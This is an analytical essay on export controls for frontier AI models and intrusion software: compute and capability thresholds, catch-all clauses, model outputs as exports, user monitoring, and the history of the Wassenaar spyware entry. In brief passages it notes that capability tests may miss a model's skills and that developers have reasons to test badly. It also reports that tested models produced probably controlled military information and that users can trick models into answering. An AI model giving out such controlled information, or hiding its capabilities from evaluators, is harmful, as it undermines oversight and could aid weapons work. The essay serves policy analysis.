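In January 2025 the United States applied a performance threshold to AI models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created a control-list category, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. Exporting these weights required a licence for every destination. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could use an exception if they met security conditions, but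 most other applicants faced a presumption of denial.

The rule restricted possession of a model more than use of it. It placed no new limits on foreigners who queried a model through an app or programming interface, so a customer in a country that could not receive the weights could still use the model's capabilities. The government was concerned about theft of the weights, which nobody could reverse.

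Officials chose training compute because they considered it a "reasonable proxy" for performance. Research had found that a model's performance depends largely on its size, its training data and the compute used to train it. Developers also set a compute budget before training, so they know in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold. But the Bureau of Industry and Security limited its claim that compute correlates with performance to models with a fixed architecture. Architectures and training methods change, and the agency said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

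The reasoning behind the 10^26 threshold was similar to that behind the MTOPS limits. Officials thought controlling models below it would be pointless, even though some had shown worrying capabilities, because these models were already in use around the world and available from foreign suppliers. The only reason that concerned danger was a forecast that the next generation of models, above the threshold, would significantly lower the barriers to serious harm.

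Open-weight models were exempt regardless of size. None was then known to exceed 10^26 operations, and the agency judged that the benefits to small companies, safety researchers and others outweighed the risks for the time being. A developer could also train an open model further without making it subject to the controls, as long as the added operations did not exceed 2 × 10^25 or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher.

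A second exemption adjusted the threshold automatically. Closed models would escape control if their training used fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model on a set of common benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer would no longer need a licence, because nobody would have reason to steal a model worse than one they could download for free. This improved on the computer limits, which the president had to keep raising by announcement, but it also let a single foreign developer loosen the American control by publishing a better model.

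The threshold was never applied to a real export. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department, under a new administration, announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department objected to the burden on American companies and to the treatment of friendly countries as second-tier, not to the use of compute as a measure. The episode therefore provides little evidence about how well the proxy would have worked.

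The European Union uses a lower threshold for a milder purpose, with no export licence involved. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its provider has to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. Publishing the weights does not exempt a model. The provider can argue that its model does not belong in the category, and the European Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold or change the threshold itself. Because the threshold only creates a presumption, a mistake does less harm. The developer of a harmless model above it faces some testing and paperwork, whereas the American rule could have meant a lost sale.

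### How fast a compute threshold decays

Suppose that better training methods cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by two-thirds every year. A capability that took 10^26 operations when the American rule appeared would take 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, in early 2027. That is far below the American threshold and just above the European one.

A threefold annual fall is close to the standard estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, performance that took 10^26 operations to reach would take 1.25 × 10^25 two years later. The uncertainty range for the halving time is five to fourteen months, which gives between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 operations.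 The estimate measures performance by how well models predict text. It leaves out most of what developers have since gained from training models to reason and use tools, so the current rate for practical skills is probably higher, though nobody has measured it for the skills that worry governments.

Distillation can further reduce the compute a developer needs. The developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, so the small model acquires some of the large one's skill without repeating its training. By the usual rule of thumb, generating a trillion words or word fragments with a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time takes about 2 × 10^23 operations, a five-hundredth of the 10^26 threshold. The American definition excluded the collection and curation of training data, which could be read to exclude even the compute used to generate these outputs. The EU counts the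 compute used to generate synthetic data. Neither counts the compute used to train the large model, although most of the small model's skill came from that training.

A count of training operations also leaves out the compute a model uses after training. A model can often do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that, for AI systems playing Hex, a tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a fifteenfold increase in compute during play. If the same ratio held in reverse for a language model, using fifteen times more compute on each answer could reduce the training compute in the example from 1.1 × 10^25 operations to about 10^24. Board games are a simple case and the ratio surely differs elsewhere, but extra compute per answer can still make up for some training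 compute.

Because of these effects, a regulator has to lower the threshold every year to keep covering the same dangerous capability, but raise it, as happened with the MTOPS limit, to avoid covering ordinary products and models available abroad. A fixed threshold gets worse in both respects, because it covers more routine models as training budgets grow, while models with the original dangerous capability increasingly fall below it.

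Training compute is still a sensible basis for deciding which models to test first, though a poor one for judging whether they are dangerous. It is easy to count and known before training ends, and the models that use the most compute are the most likely to have capabilities that nobody has seen before.

### Testing the capability itself

Several AI companies have defined thresholds by capability instead. One threshold in Anthropic's 2024 safety policy was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model reaches the "High" cybersecurity level in the 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* if, among other things, it can automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities that matter in practice. When a model crosses such a threshold, the company's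 own policy requires stronger safeguards.

Capability thresholds solve most of the problems with compute thresholds. A small, distilled model that can help build a weapon crosses the line just as a large one does, and testers can give a model extra time and tools and see what difference they make. Thresholds can also be set separately for each subject, so a model might need strict safeguards for biology and few for anything else. Policies that use capability thresholds still give compute a smaller role. Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, called for a full assessment once a model's "effective compute", which adjusts for better training methods, had grown fourfold.

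The difficulty shifts to testing, because "significantly help" has no unit of measurement. Companies approximate it with exam questions, simulated tasks and trials that compare novices with and without the model. Someone then has to judge whether the results show that the model has crossed the threshold, whereas a wavelength can be read from a data sheet.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. Once models answer nearly all of a test's questions, the test is saturated and cannot show whether a new model is slightly better than the last or far better. Saturation matters most when a company wants to show that a model is safe, because the easiest evidence is a low score on a test that any dangerous model would pass. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model crossed its weapons threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule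 this out as it had for earlier models, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. That choice was reasonable, but it meant that users faced restrictions because the tests could not rule out the danger. Harder tests help, though perhaps not for long, given how sharply successive Claude models differed on the Firefox experiment.

Tests can also err in the other direction, when testers fail to bring out a skill that the model has (incomplete elicitation). *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) examined techniques such as better prompting and access to tools. Most improved benchmark results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. A company can leave a safety margin for such improvements, but it has to guess how large it should be, and if it releases the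 model's weights openly, it has to guess correctly the first time. The company also runs the test itself, and has the same reason to test badly as an exporter who wants to avoid a licence.

Better testing could reduce all of these uncertainties, but it would not solve the problem that defeated the limits on encryption. Officials could measure that capability exactly, but harmless users needed it too.

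## What do catch-all clauses add to a list?

A catch-all clause requires a licence for an item that is not on any control list, based on who will use it or what they will use it for. Officials can therefore treat customers differently even when they cannot tell the products apart, which offers a way around the problem that defeated the limits on encryption.

Lists leave gaps for several reasons. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, note that drafters have trouble covering fast-moving technology, and that products outside the technical thresholds can still serve the purposes that worry governments. Governments also leave some gaps deliberately. The EU's list covers surveillance tools built specifically for police and intelligence agencies, but governments have not wanted to add tools with wide civilian uses because they fear disrupting trade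 in legitimate security products. US agencies have also been slow to list AI software. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean 2025) argues that they held back because many such controls would not work.

### The American rules

The United States introduced its catch-all clauses in the early 1990s to cover goods that were widely available but useful for making missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In August 1991 the government also restricted what Americans could do for such weapons programmes, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). The government added rules on foreign military intelligence in January 2021.

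These clauses are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on dual-use exports. The principal ones work as follows.

- For weapons of mass destruction and missiles, the rules cover any item of US origin, however simple. An exporter, American or foreign, needs a licence if it knows that the item will help someone develop, make or use such a weapon.

- For military intelligence, the rule also covers any item, but only for certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Officials start from a presumption that they will refuse the licence, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*.

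- For ordinary military use, the rule is narrower. In 2024 it covered only a supplementary list of items and six countries. The Bureau proposed that July to extend it to every item under its jurisdiction and to more countries. It also proposed wider limits on Americans' activities, which were still absent from the regulations in August 2026.

- The Entity List names companies and people whom officials consider a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply them, even with goods that anyone else could buy freely.

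*Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, a separate rule in the government's online code of regulations (the eCFR), covers help rather than goods. US persons, including American companies and anyone in the country, need a licence to "support" the weapons programmes or military-intelligence bodies that the rule describes. Support includes performing any service that the person knows may assist those programmes or bodies. An American engineer would need a licence to help a foreign government design a biological weapon, even if the work used only free foreign software and the engineer exported nothing.

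Most of these rules depend on what the exporter knows. The regulations count "an awareness of a high probability" as knowledge, and officials can infer that awareness if someone consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided them. Carlson and Huneke, in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*, point out that an American law against foreign bribery has used the same standard since 1988. In one bribery case, the defendant knew that corruption was pervasive in the country and that privatisations there were especially prone to it. He also knew of press reports that his business partner was corrupt, and he had put shell companies between them. Together, these facts showed that he was aware of a high probability of bribery. Similarly, if something about an order looks abnormal (a "red flag"), the exporter has to resolve the suspicion before shipping.

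### Is-informed letters

Officials sometimes know things about a buyer that the seller does not, and an is-informed letter lets them act on that information. In the letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells a company that specified exports need a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that the items will reach a weapons programme or a military-intelligence body. The Bureau does not have to show that the buyer intends this. Under the US-persons rule, officials can give the notice orally if a signed letter follows within two working days. The Bureau says companies must also halt shipments already in transit until they obtain a licence.

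The main advantage is speed, since a change to the Wassenaar list can take twenty months to bind a European exporter, while a letter takes effect at once. The government also needs only to identify a company and product, not write a technical description that fits a whole industry. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the Bureau is using these letters more often and sent some to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025 about products for China. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor can keep selling a similar product until it gets one too. In June 2026 the government relied partly on the military-intelligence version of this power to require licences for two of Anthropic's models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

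The government can also inform everyone at once by publishing a notice. In October 2022 it told US persons that they needed a licence to support chip production at advanced factories in China, on the grounds that such work "could involve" weapons of mass destruction. Used this way, a catch-all clause works largely like a list, because the requirement depends on how advanced the factory is and not on what a particular chip is for. It therefore restricts both harmless and harmful uses.

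### The European rules

Article 4 of the European Union's *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021) covers unlisted items intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for illegally exported military goods. Military use here means only building the item into weapons and other listed military goods, or using it to produce or maintain them. An army's use of an ordinary program on its office computers does not obviously qualify.

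Article 5, which the EU added in 2021 amid concern about spyware, covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. A cyber-surveillance item must be "specially designed" for covert surveillance. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) interpret this to mean that covert surveillance was the main purpose of the product's design, though it may have other uses. A general AI model would fail that test, but under the guidelines a complete system that combines ordinary monitoring equipment with AI could qualify.

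The EU regulates technical assistance as well as goods, and its definition of assistance includes instruction and advice given electronically, which fairly describes what an AI model provides. But the EU-wide requirement applies only to assistance related to listed items, unless a member state extends it. The American rule on services is not limited to listed items.

The two systems also differ in how much an exporter has to know before it must act.

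| What the exporter has | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A notice from officials | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| Definite knowledge of a covered use | Needs a licence | Must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence |
| Awareness of a high probability | Counts as knowledge, so it needs a licence | May fall short of being "aware", but a member state can require a licence if there are grounds for suspicion |
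| A purely theoretical worry | No licence, but must resolve any red flags | No duty to notify, but must have made enquiries |

Under the Council's guidelines, an exporter is "aware" only if it has positive knowledge of the intended misuse, but it cannot remain passive and has to gather enough information to assess the risk.

### An order from a distributor

Suppose a company sells a vulnerability scanner, a program that finds weak points in a network so the owner can fix them. The program is not on any control list. A distributor abroad orders fifty copies for "a government client" and declines to name the client.

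An American seller checks the distributor against the Entity List and finds nothing. But the distributor hasn't named its client, which is a red flag, so the seller asks again. If the client is a research institute that turns out to belong to Chinese military intelligence, the seller needs a licence and will probably not get one. If the client is a public hospital, the seller can ship. The case is harder if the answer is plausible but the seller cannot check it. The seller may then decide in good faith that it has resolved its doubts, unless officials who know more about the distributor send an is-informed letter.

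A European seller would start with Article 4, which applies only if the order is connected to weapons, or to military goods in the situations described above. It would then have to decide whether the scanner is a cyber-surveillance item. Under the guidelines, network security tools generally are not, but Bromley and Maletta think some might qualify because attackers can use them too. Even if the scanner qualifies, unease about a nameless client is not positive knowledge, so the seller has no duty to notify anyone. In a member state that has adopted the stricter test of suspicion, however, the same unease could mean that the seller needs a licence.

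The outcomes would differ again if the client were a secret police force that jails journalists. Article 5 would apply if the scanner qualified. The American clauses on weapons and military intelligence would not apply, though officials could have put the force on the Entity List.

### How well the clauses work

The available figures show that regulators block few exports. Mulassano's *Dual-use goods* reports that EU authorities approved €77.6 billion of dual-use trade in 2024 and blocked 487 transactions worth €200 million, or about a quarter of one percent by value. Companies made 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance products that year. These figures give little idea of what catch-all clauses achieve, because they include listed goods and leave out sales that companies dropped after making their own checks. Preventing those sales may be the clauses' main effect.

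Bromley and Maletta reported in October 2024 that use of Article 5 had been limited, probably because exporters were unsure how to apply it. Companies had asked for worked examples when the Commission published draft guidelines in 2023, but the final version contained none. National rules also differ, so two companies with the same order and the same doubts can have different duties. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2025) lists Finland as requiring a licence when an exporter has grounds for suspecting one of the Article 4 uses, a test that each member state can choose whether to adopt. Belgium has separate Flemish and Walloon decrees, according to the European Commission (2026).

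Compliance costs are harder to measure because they are mostly staff time. The EU guidelines call for exporters to assess each end use individually. Carlson and Huneke argue that strengthening checks early costs a company less than fighting regulators later. They advise companies for a living, so they have an interest in saying this, but the point is reasonable. Careful checking costs a small software company proportionately more than a large manufacturer with its own export lawyers.

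The strongest evidence that catch-all clauses have failed is the large number of Western electronic components, many of them ordinary consumer parts, found in Russian and Iranian missiles and drones from battlefields. Intermediaries can move such parts without any manufacturer dealing directly with a weapons maker. A catch-all clause requires the manufacturer to ask who the customer is, but it can't ensure that a distributor answers truthfully. When officials put one buyer on the Entity List, orders can shift to an unlisted subsidiary or a newly formed company. US agencies issued at least seven alerts and advisories about such evasion between June 2022 and December 2023.

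### Existing rules and help with weapons

Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf, writing for CSET when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, argued that catch-all rules already cover some of the uses of AI that people fear. A company needs a licence to export an American model if it knows the buyer will use it to develop a biological weapon, even if no list mentions AI. The US-persons rule applies to any American who uses a model to help such a project, even a free foreign model. If a foreign company plans to pass an American model to a possible missile developer, officials can tell the company that it needs a licence, which they would probably refuse. None of these rules requires a compute threshold or a capability test. Weinstein and Wolf recommend the controls on US persons as an option when officials cannot define a clear technical threshold for dangerous AI.

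The US-persons rule seems the most useful of these for AI companies, because it covers services. A company that answers questions from its own servers may not be exporting its model. Mayer Brown notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. But the company is still performing a service, and it needs a licence if it knows that the service may assist a weapons programme the rule covers.

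Weinstein and Wolf concede that the rules do not cover people who neither know of a weapons use nor receive a notice about one, foreigners abroad using technology outside US jurisdiction, or activity entirely within the United States that involves no foreigners. There is also a gap in computer security. A hacker working for Russian military intelligence is a prohibited customer, but the weapons and military-intelligence clauses do not cover an ordinary criminal gang that wants to extort money from hospitals.

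The Bureau has since applied the clauses to the chips used for training AI. Its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns chip sellers and cloud companies that they may need a licence if they know that a model trained for a Chinese-headquartered company will serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, argues that such guidance itself gives exporters "knowledge". The guidance certainly makes ignorance of the general danger a poor excuse, but it does not help a cloud company work out which of its customers is dangerous.

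### Are a model's answers exports?

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* relies on the export control lists instead. The lists cover technical information as well as physical goods, and they define that information by what it is for, regardless of who or what produced it. The article argues that if an engineer needs a licence to email a missile guidance design abroad, an AI company needs one before its model gives the same design to a foreign user.

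The Law Reform Institute worked with a specialist in US arms-export rules to test whether models from four leading American developers would produce controlled information. The testers asked straightforward questions without tricks, and every model produced information that probably counts as controlled in at least one category of military equipment. They did not build anything from the information, so the test does not show that it was correct or would work.

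The article gives three reasons why a model's answers may not qualify for the exemption for published information, even though models learn largely from public text. First, a model can combine scattered facts into something that nobody has published. Second, some training material may not meet the legal tests for published information, which are stricter for military technology than for dual-use technology. Third, a private answer to one user is not a publication, even if anyone could have asked the question. The first reason is the most persuasive, but it means that someone has to compare an answer with everything published to know whether it is exempt.

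On this analysis, the developer is the exporter, at least when it runs the model itself, and the user is the recipient. The developer decides who gets access. Civil penalties do not depend on fault, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering. The earlier opinions on remote access may not protect the developer, because an answer that contains a design transfers technology to the user.

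### A provider with millions of users

Weinstein and Wolf's approach depends on knowledge, and a large AI provider knows little about most of its users. A missile engineer might ask one company's model about heat-resistant coatings and another's about vibration, then find the rest in textbooks. Each provider sees only a few questions that students and aircraft engineers also ask. Neither has positive knowledge of a weapons project or is aware of a high probability of one. By contrast, the distributor in the earlier example placed an order large enough for someone to notice.

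Controlling outputs avoids the question of purpose, but the outputs are hard to classify. Deciding whether a piece of information is controlled can take an expert hours, and the answer depends on the recipient. In the Just Security article's example, the same information may need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, could be a deemed export if a South African in the United States receives it, and may be prohibited altogether for a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about both nationality and location. A developer could refuse every question near a controlled subject, but it would lose many harmless users because these subjects include much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and computing. The article therefore argues that regulators should concentrate on the most sensitive subjects and not demand perfect compliance.

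The best reply to both difficulties is that a provider can learn far more about a user than one conversation reveals. It has account names, payment details and connection records, and it can keep a history of each user's questions. Automated monitoring can search that history for patterns that no single question would show. If the provider finds such a pattern, ignoring it looks like conscious disregard, and a provider that switched off its monitoring to avoid finding out might be guilty of wilful avoidance. The Bureau stated in 2025 that exporters may not "self-blind".

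What a provider can learn from monitoring depends on the error rate. Suppose 50 of a provider's 10 million users want help with a weapon, and monitoring flags 90 percent of them and one in a thousand of everyone else. It flags 45 dangerous users and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flagged user in 200 is dangerous, which is far short of a high probability. Human reviewers would have to read the flagged histories, and perhaps ask some users what they were working on, before the provider knew anything in the legal sense about a particular person.

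The law is also unclear about when a company knows what is in its own records. Export Law Blog, discussing charges against Amplifier Research, points out that the regulations do not say when a company knows something, or whether each employee's knowledge counts. GW Thompson Law asks whether an outside tip is enough to give a company knowledge if the recipient may never have read it. The same question applies to automated flags that no employee has opened, and a large provider may have thousands of them.

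Monitoring can make catch-all clauses useful against people who return repeatedly to the same project through one account. It helps much less when someone spreads the work across several accounts or companies, because no single provider then has enough information to recognize the project. Officials could supply the missing information in an is-informed letter if they have learned of the project some other way. A developer that has published its model's weights has no usage records to search.

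## What happened when states tried to control intrusion software?

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, then 41 states, added intrusion software to their dual-use list. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to governments that used it against their critics. No earlier entry had come so close to controlling hacking ability. The drafters defined intrusion software by technique, and computer security defenders use many of the same techniques as attackers.

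### The spyware trade

The Arab uprisings of 2011 drew public attention to the trade in surveillance technology. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Internet Freedom and Export Controls* (2016), the archives of fallen regimes helped to show that European and North American companies had sold it to security agencies in countries such as Libya and Bahrain. Digitale Gesellschaft (2014), a German digital rights group, reported that the industry had grown from almost nothing in 2001 to about $5 billion a year.

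Two spyware makers, Hacking Team of Italy and Gamma International, based in Britain and Germany, became notorious. Gamma sold FinFisher, which installed spyware on a target's machine by exploiting weaknesses in the way programs update themselves. A lawsuit in Washington alleged that Ethiopia's government had used Gamma's technology to spy on an American citizen in Maryland. Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, had discovered the spying.

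The control lists did not cover some of these products. The British and French governments, which critics blamed for allowing such sales, each proposed an addition. One resulting entry covers systems that monitor and analyse internet traffic, and it caused little trouble. The other covers items related to intrusion software.

Human rights groups had a strong case for both. Police and intelligence agencies were the intended customers, and some of those agencies tortured people. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) calls the products "single-use" for this reason, even though they are on a dual-use list. A licence requirement would let a government block a sale and would create a record of who was selling what to whom. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, reviewed sales brochures and technical documents and concluded that the entries covered only a narrow set of systems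 marketed for intelligence work.

### The definition and the controlled items

The definition of intrusion software has a condition about evasion and a condition about effect, and software has to meet both.

- Evasion means that someone "specially designed or modified" the software to avoid detection by "monitoring tools" or to defeat "protective countermeasures". Monitoring tools include antivirus products, as Sean (2015) of the security company F-Secure points out in *Problematic Wassenaar Definitions*. Countermeasures include defences built into ordinary operating systems, such as loading a program at random memory addresses so that an attacker cannot predict where anything is.

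- The effect can be to extract or change data, which describes spyware. It can also be to modify a program's "standard execution path" so that the device runs instructions from outside, which describes most exploits.

- A note excludes debuggers, tools for reverse engineering and hypervisors, which let one computer run several operating systems.

Members controlled equipment and software specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology (technical information) for developing it, but they did not require a licence for intrusion software itself. The apparent reason, according to Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software … Put Security Research and Defense At Risk*, is that a control on malicious code would stop researchers from exchanging samples of it. Any dissident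 who crossed a border with an infected phone would also have counted as an exporter. The drafters wanted to control the console that a police officer uses to infect and command other people's phones. People involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they did not mean to control exploits that researchers use.

The Just Security article expressed doubt that the text made this distinction. A security auditor may have a rootkit, which is a program that hides an intruder's presence, and a second program that installs it. The text controls the installer but not the rootkit, though one person may have written both as a single piece of work.

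Access Now notes that the entry also lacks the numerical performance limits that other entries in the computer category often use. In *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, argues that the drafters tried to describe a class of capabilities without referring to anyone's intent. Export controls commonly take this approach, but Bratus thinks it fails for software.

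### A report, a testing tool and an updater

Suppose a researcher in Switzerland finds a flaw in an American company's browser. Telling the company where the flaw is would probably have needed no licence. But the company may doubt that the flaw matters, so the researcher attaches a working exploit and explains how it gets past the browser's defences. The 2013 entry did not control the exploit, which is intrusion software, but it did control the explanation, which is technology for developing intrusion software. If the researcher had published the explanation, the list's exemption for public information would presumably have applied. The entry therefore made it legally easier to publish the details of a flaw than to send them privately to the company that could fix it.

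A penetration tester attacks a client's network, with the client's consent, to find its weak points. The tester's program may hold a collection of exploits, send one to a machine on the network and then control that machine. The 2013 text covered such programs, even when the client consented, because they deliver and operate intrusion software.

An automatic updater is harder to classify. It brings in code from outside and changes how a program runs, so it can meet the condition about effect. But an ordinary updater does not evade or defeat anything, so on a careful reading it falls outside the definition. Bratus and colleagues read the definition more broadly and argue that it squarely fits Detours, a Microsoft software library that engineers use to patch and monitor programs by intercepting and altering them as they run. That reading seems too broad, because altering a program is not the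 same as defeating its protections. Still, some security products do have to get around a system's defences to install themselves, and a company's lawyers could not be sure which products a regulator would include.

### What the researchers feared

Dullien (2015) argues in *Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security* that a researcher has to build a reliable attack to prove that the attack is possible and avoid raising a false alarm. A reliable attack is dangerous, and military and intelligence agencies will want it.

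Vague rules would then give those agencies power over researchers. Dullien imagines a researcher called Bob, who reports browser flaws to an American company. Officers from his country's intelligence service invite him for coffee and tell him that his reports broke the export law. They promise him future licences if the service can use each exploit for three months first. Bob could avoid this pressure by selling exploits to his own government, so a measure against surveillance would have given the state better tools for it. Dullien also worried about researchers who analyse spyware to expose it, since they routinely send samples to colleagues abroad.

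This partly overstates what the members had agreed. An export control requires a licence but does not make research a crime, and the drafters had deliberately left exploits themselves uncontrolled. But later practice moved towards Dullien's reading. Bromley and Brockmann's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (2026) reports that some governments now treat exploits as covered. One official told them that the exception was for exploits connected to vulnerability disclosure, the process of reporting flaws so that someone can fix them.

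Bratus and colleagues worried instead about automation. In addition to samples, researchers had begun to exchange programs that automatically find flaws and write exploits. These programs help defenders decide which flaws to repair first, because a flaw that a machine can exploit is urgent. But the programs also generate intrusion software, so the entry covered them.

Spyware has to send data out of a device secretly, which defensive work mostly does not require. The proposed definition would therefore have controlled software designed to transmit data it did not create, unless the data's creator, a user or an administrator had given informed permission. Penetration testers have permission, and an exploit that only demonstrates a flaw need not send anything. This definition fits spyware much better than the 2013 one does. But it would miss an exploit sold separately to a spyware company,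 and it might cover ordinary apps that collect data on terms few users have read.

### The American proposal and the 2017 revision

The EU added the entry to its own list in 2014. The United States usually adopts Wassenaar changes in about six months, but this time the Bureau of Industry and Security took until May 2015, and it published a proposal for comment instead of a final rule.

The proposal went further than the Wassenaar text. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, reports that commercial penetration-testing products would have needed licences, and so might any exploit sent abroad or shared with a foreign national. The Bureau also removed exemptions that would have applied to commercially available software, and it made no exception for security research. It singled out zero-day exploits, which attack flaws unknown to the software's maker, and outlined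 a policy of refusing licences by default.

Google, Cisco, Symantec and many independent researchers objected to the rule. Security companies pointed out that their products also hook into a system and modify its code. The Bureau published a long list of questions and answers to reassure people, but Bratus (2015) said in a formal comment that the answers fixed neither the rule's breadth nor its ambiguity. Some groups that had campaigned against spyware were also unhappy with the rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2015) filed joint comments that set out the evidence of human rights abuses and recommended ways to narrow it.

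*Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, by Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), partly blames the process. States had agreed on the entry, and American officials had drafted their proposal, with little public debate. Many of the objections came from people who do this work every day, and officials could have heard them in 2013.

The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal. On 1 March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the United States would ask the other members to remove the control on technology for developing intrusion software, and would keep discussing the controls on equipment and software. Most members had already put the entry into law and had little reason to reopen it. The American delegation failed to persuade them in December 2016, even after adding security experts, but succeeded a year later.

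The changes of December 2017 dealt with two of the three cases above. Members exempted technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to a cyber incident, so the Swiss researcher could send the full explanation to the browser company. They also excluded software that carries out updates authorised by a system's owner or operator. The term "command and control" replaced the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software, and it describes a spyware console more exactly. A note preserves governments' right to check that people who rely on the exemptions are complying with the rules.

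Penetration-testing tools got no exemption. Bromley and Maletta see signs that some governments use the intrusion-software entry to regulate advanced penetration-testing tools, which attackers can repurpose. In 2026 companies were still unsure whether they needed a licence to develop an exploit for testing a client's defences if nobody planned to report the flaw it used. A British notice from 2015 remains the only national guidance devoted to the entry.

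The United States adopted the revised controls in 2021, eight years after the original agreement, and they took effect early in 2022. It added a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies and researchers send items for legitimate security work to most destinations without applying for a licence. The American rule depends on destination, purpose and what the software does. The Carnegie testimony of 2016 had suggested a similar approach, with full review for countries that systematically violate human rights and only a notification for the rest.

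### Licences, refusals and two companies

EU states have published some figures on how they apply the entry. Bromley and Maletta collected them from the European Commission's reports.

| Year | Licences for items related to intrusion software | Refusals for all listed surveillance items |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7 | no figure |
| 2016 | 25 | 17 |
| 2017 | 16 | 34 |
| 2018 | 13 | no figure |
| 2019 | 8 | 81 |
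| 2020 | 10 | 32 |
| 2021 | 11 | 35 |
| 2022 | 20 (applications) | 37 |

Refusals for intrusion software can be identified only in the 2017 figures, which record 13 refusals and 16 licences. Refusals are much rarer in EU dual-use trade as a whole. One year's figures are weak evidence, but they suggest that officials did not approve these exports automatically. The data do not distinguish between licences for spyware, exploits and testing tools, and only 14 of the 27 member states supplied figures for 2022.

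A list entry achieves little when officials do not use it, as the case of Hacking Team shows. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of the company's data, which revealed that it had dealt with security agencies in more than 20 countries, including Sudan. In January 2016 a Symantec vice-president told Congress that Italian authorities had given Hacking Team a global licence, which let it export freely to many of the countries the entry was meant to stop from getting such tools. A new owner bought the company in 2019 and renamed it Memento Labs.

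FinFisher reportedly responded to the new control by moving work to offices in states outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Prosecutors in Munich still investigated the company, and its German companies filed for insolvency in 2022 during the investigation. In 2023 the prosecutors charged four former managers with selling spyware to Turkey without an export licence. This might not have been an offence if intrusion software had not been added to the control list.

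The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that after the two companies declined, government buyers moved to newer suppliers such as NSO Group, Cytrox and Candiru. NSO and Candiru are Israeli, and Israel is not a Wassenaar member. It has its own version of the controls but narrowed them in 2016. Bromley and Maletta identified 43 companies that make spyware, including 11 in Israel, nine in Italy and five in India.

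Some exports went ahead because a government approved them. Greece admitted in 2022 that it had licensed Intellexa, another spyware company, to export its Predator product to Madagascar. Export controls also did little to stop European governments from spying on their own opponents, since selling listed spyware from one EU state to another does not require the same licence. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) concludes that the EU has failed to prevent surveillance exports to governments that violate rights. The European Commission began a general evaluation of the EU's dual-use regulation the month after the report was published.

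American measures against named companies seem to have done more. The United States put NSO and Candiru on its Entity List in 2021 and Intellexa and Cytrox companies in 2023, and imposed financial sanctions on people and companies linked to Intellexa in 2024. Bromley and Maletta write that these measures, helped by visa bans and limits on what US agencies could buy, are widely credited with a significant effect on their targets. Officials targeted the companies for what they had done, so the measures did not require a definition of intrusion software that left everyone else unaffected.

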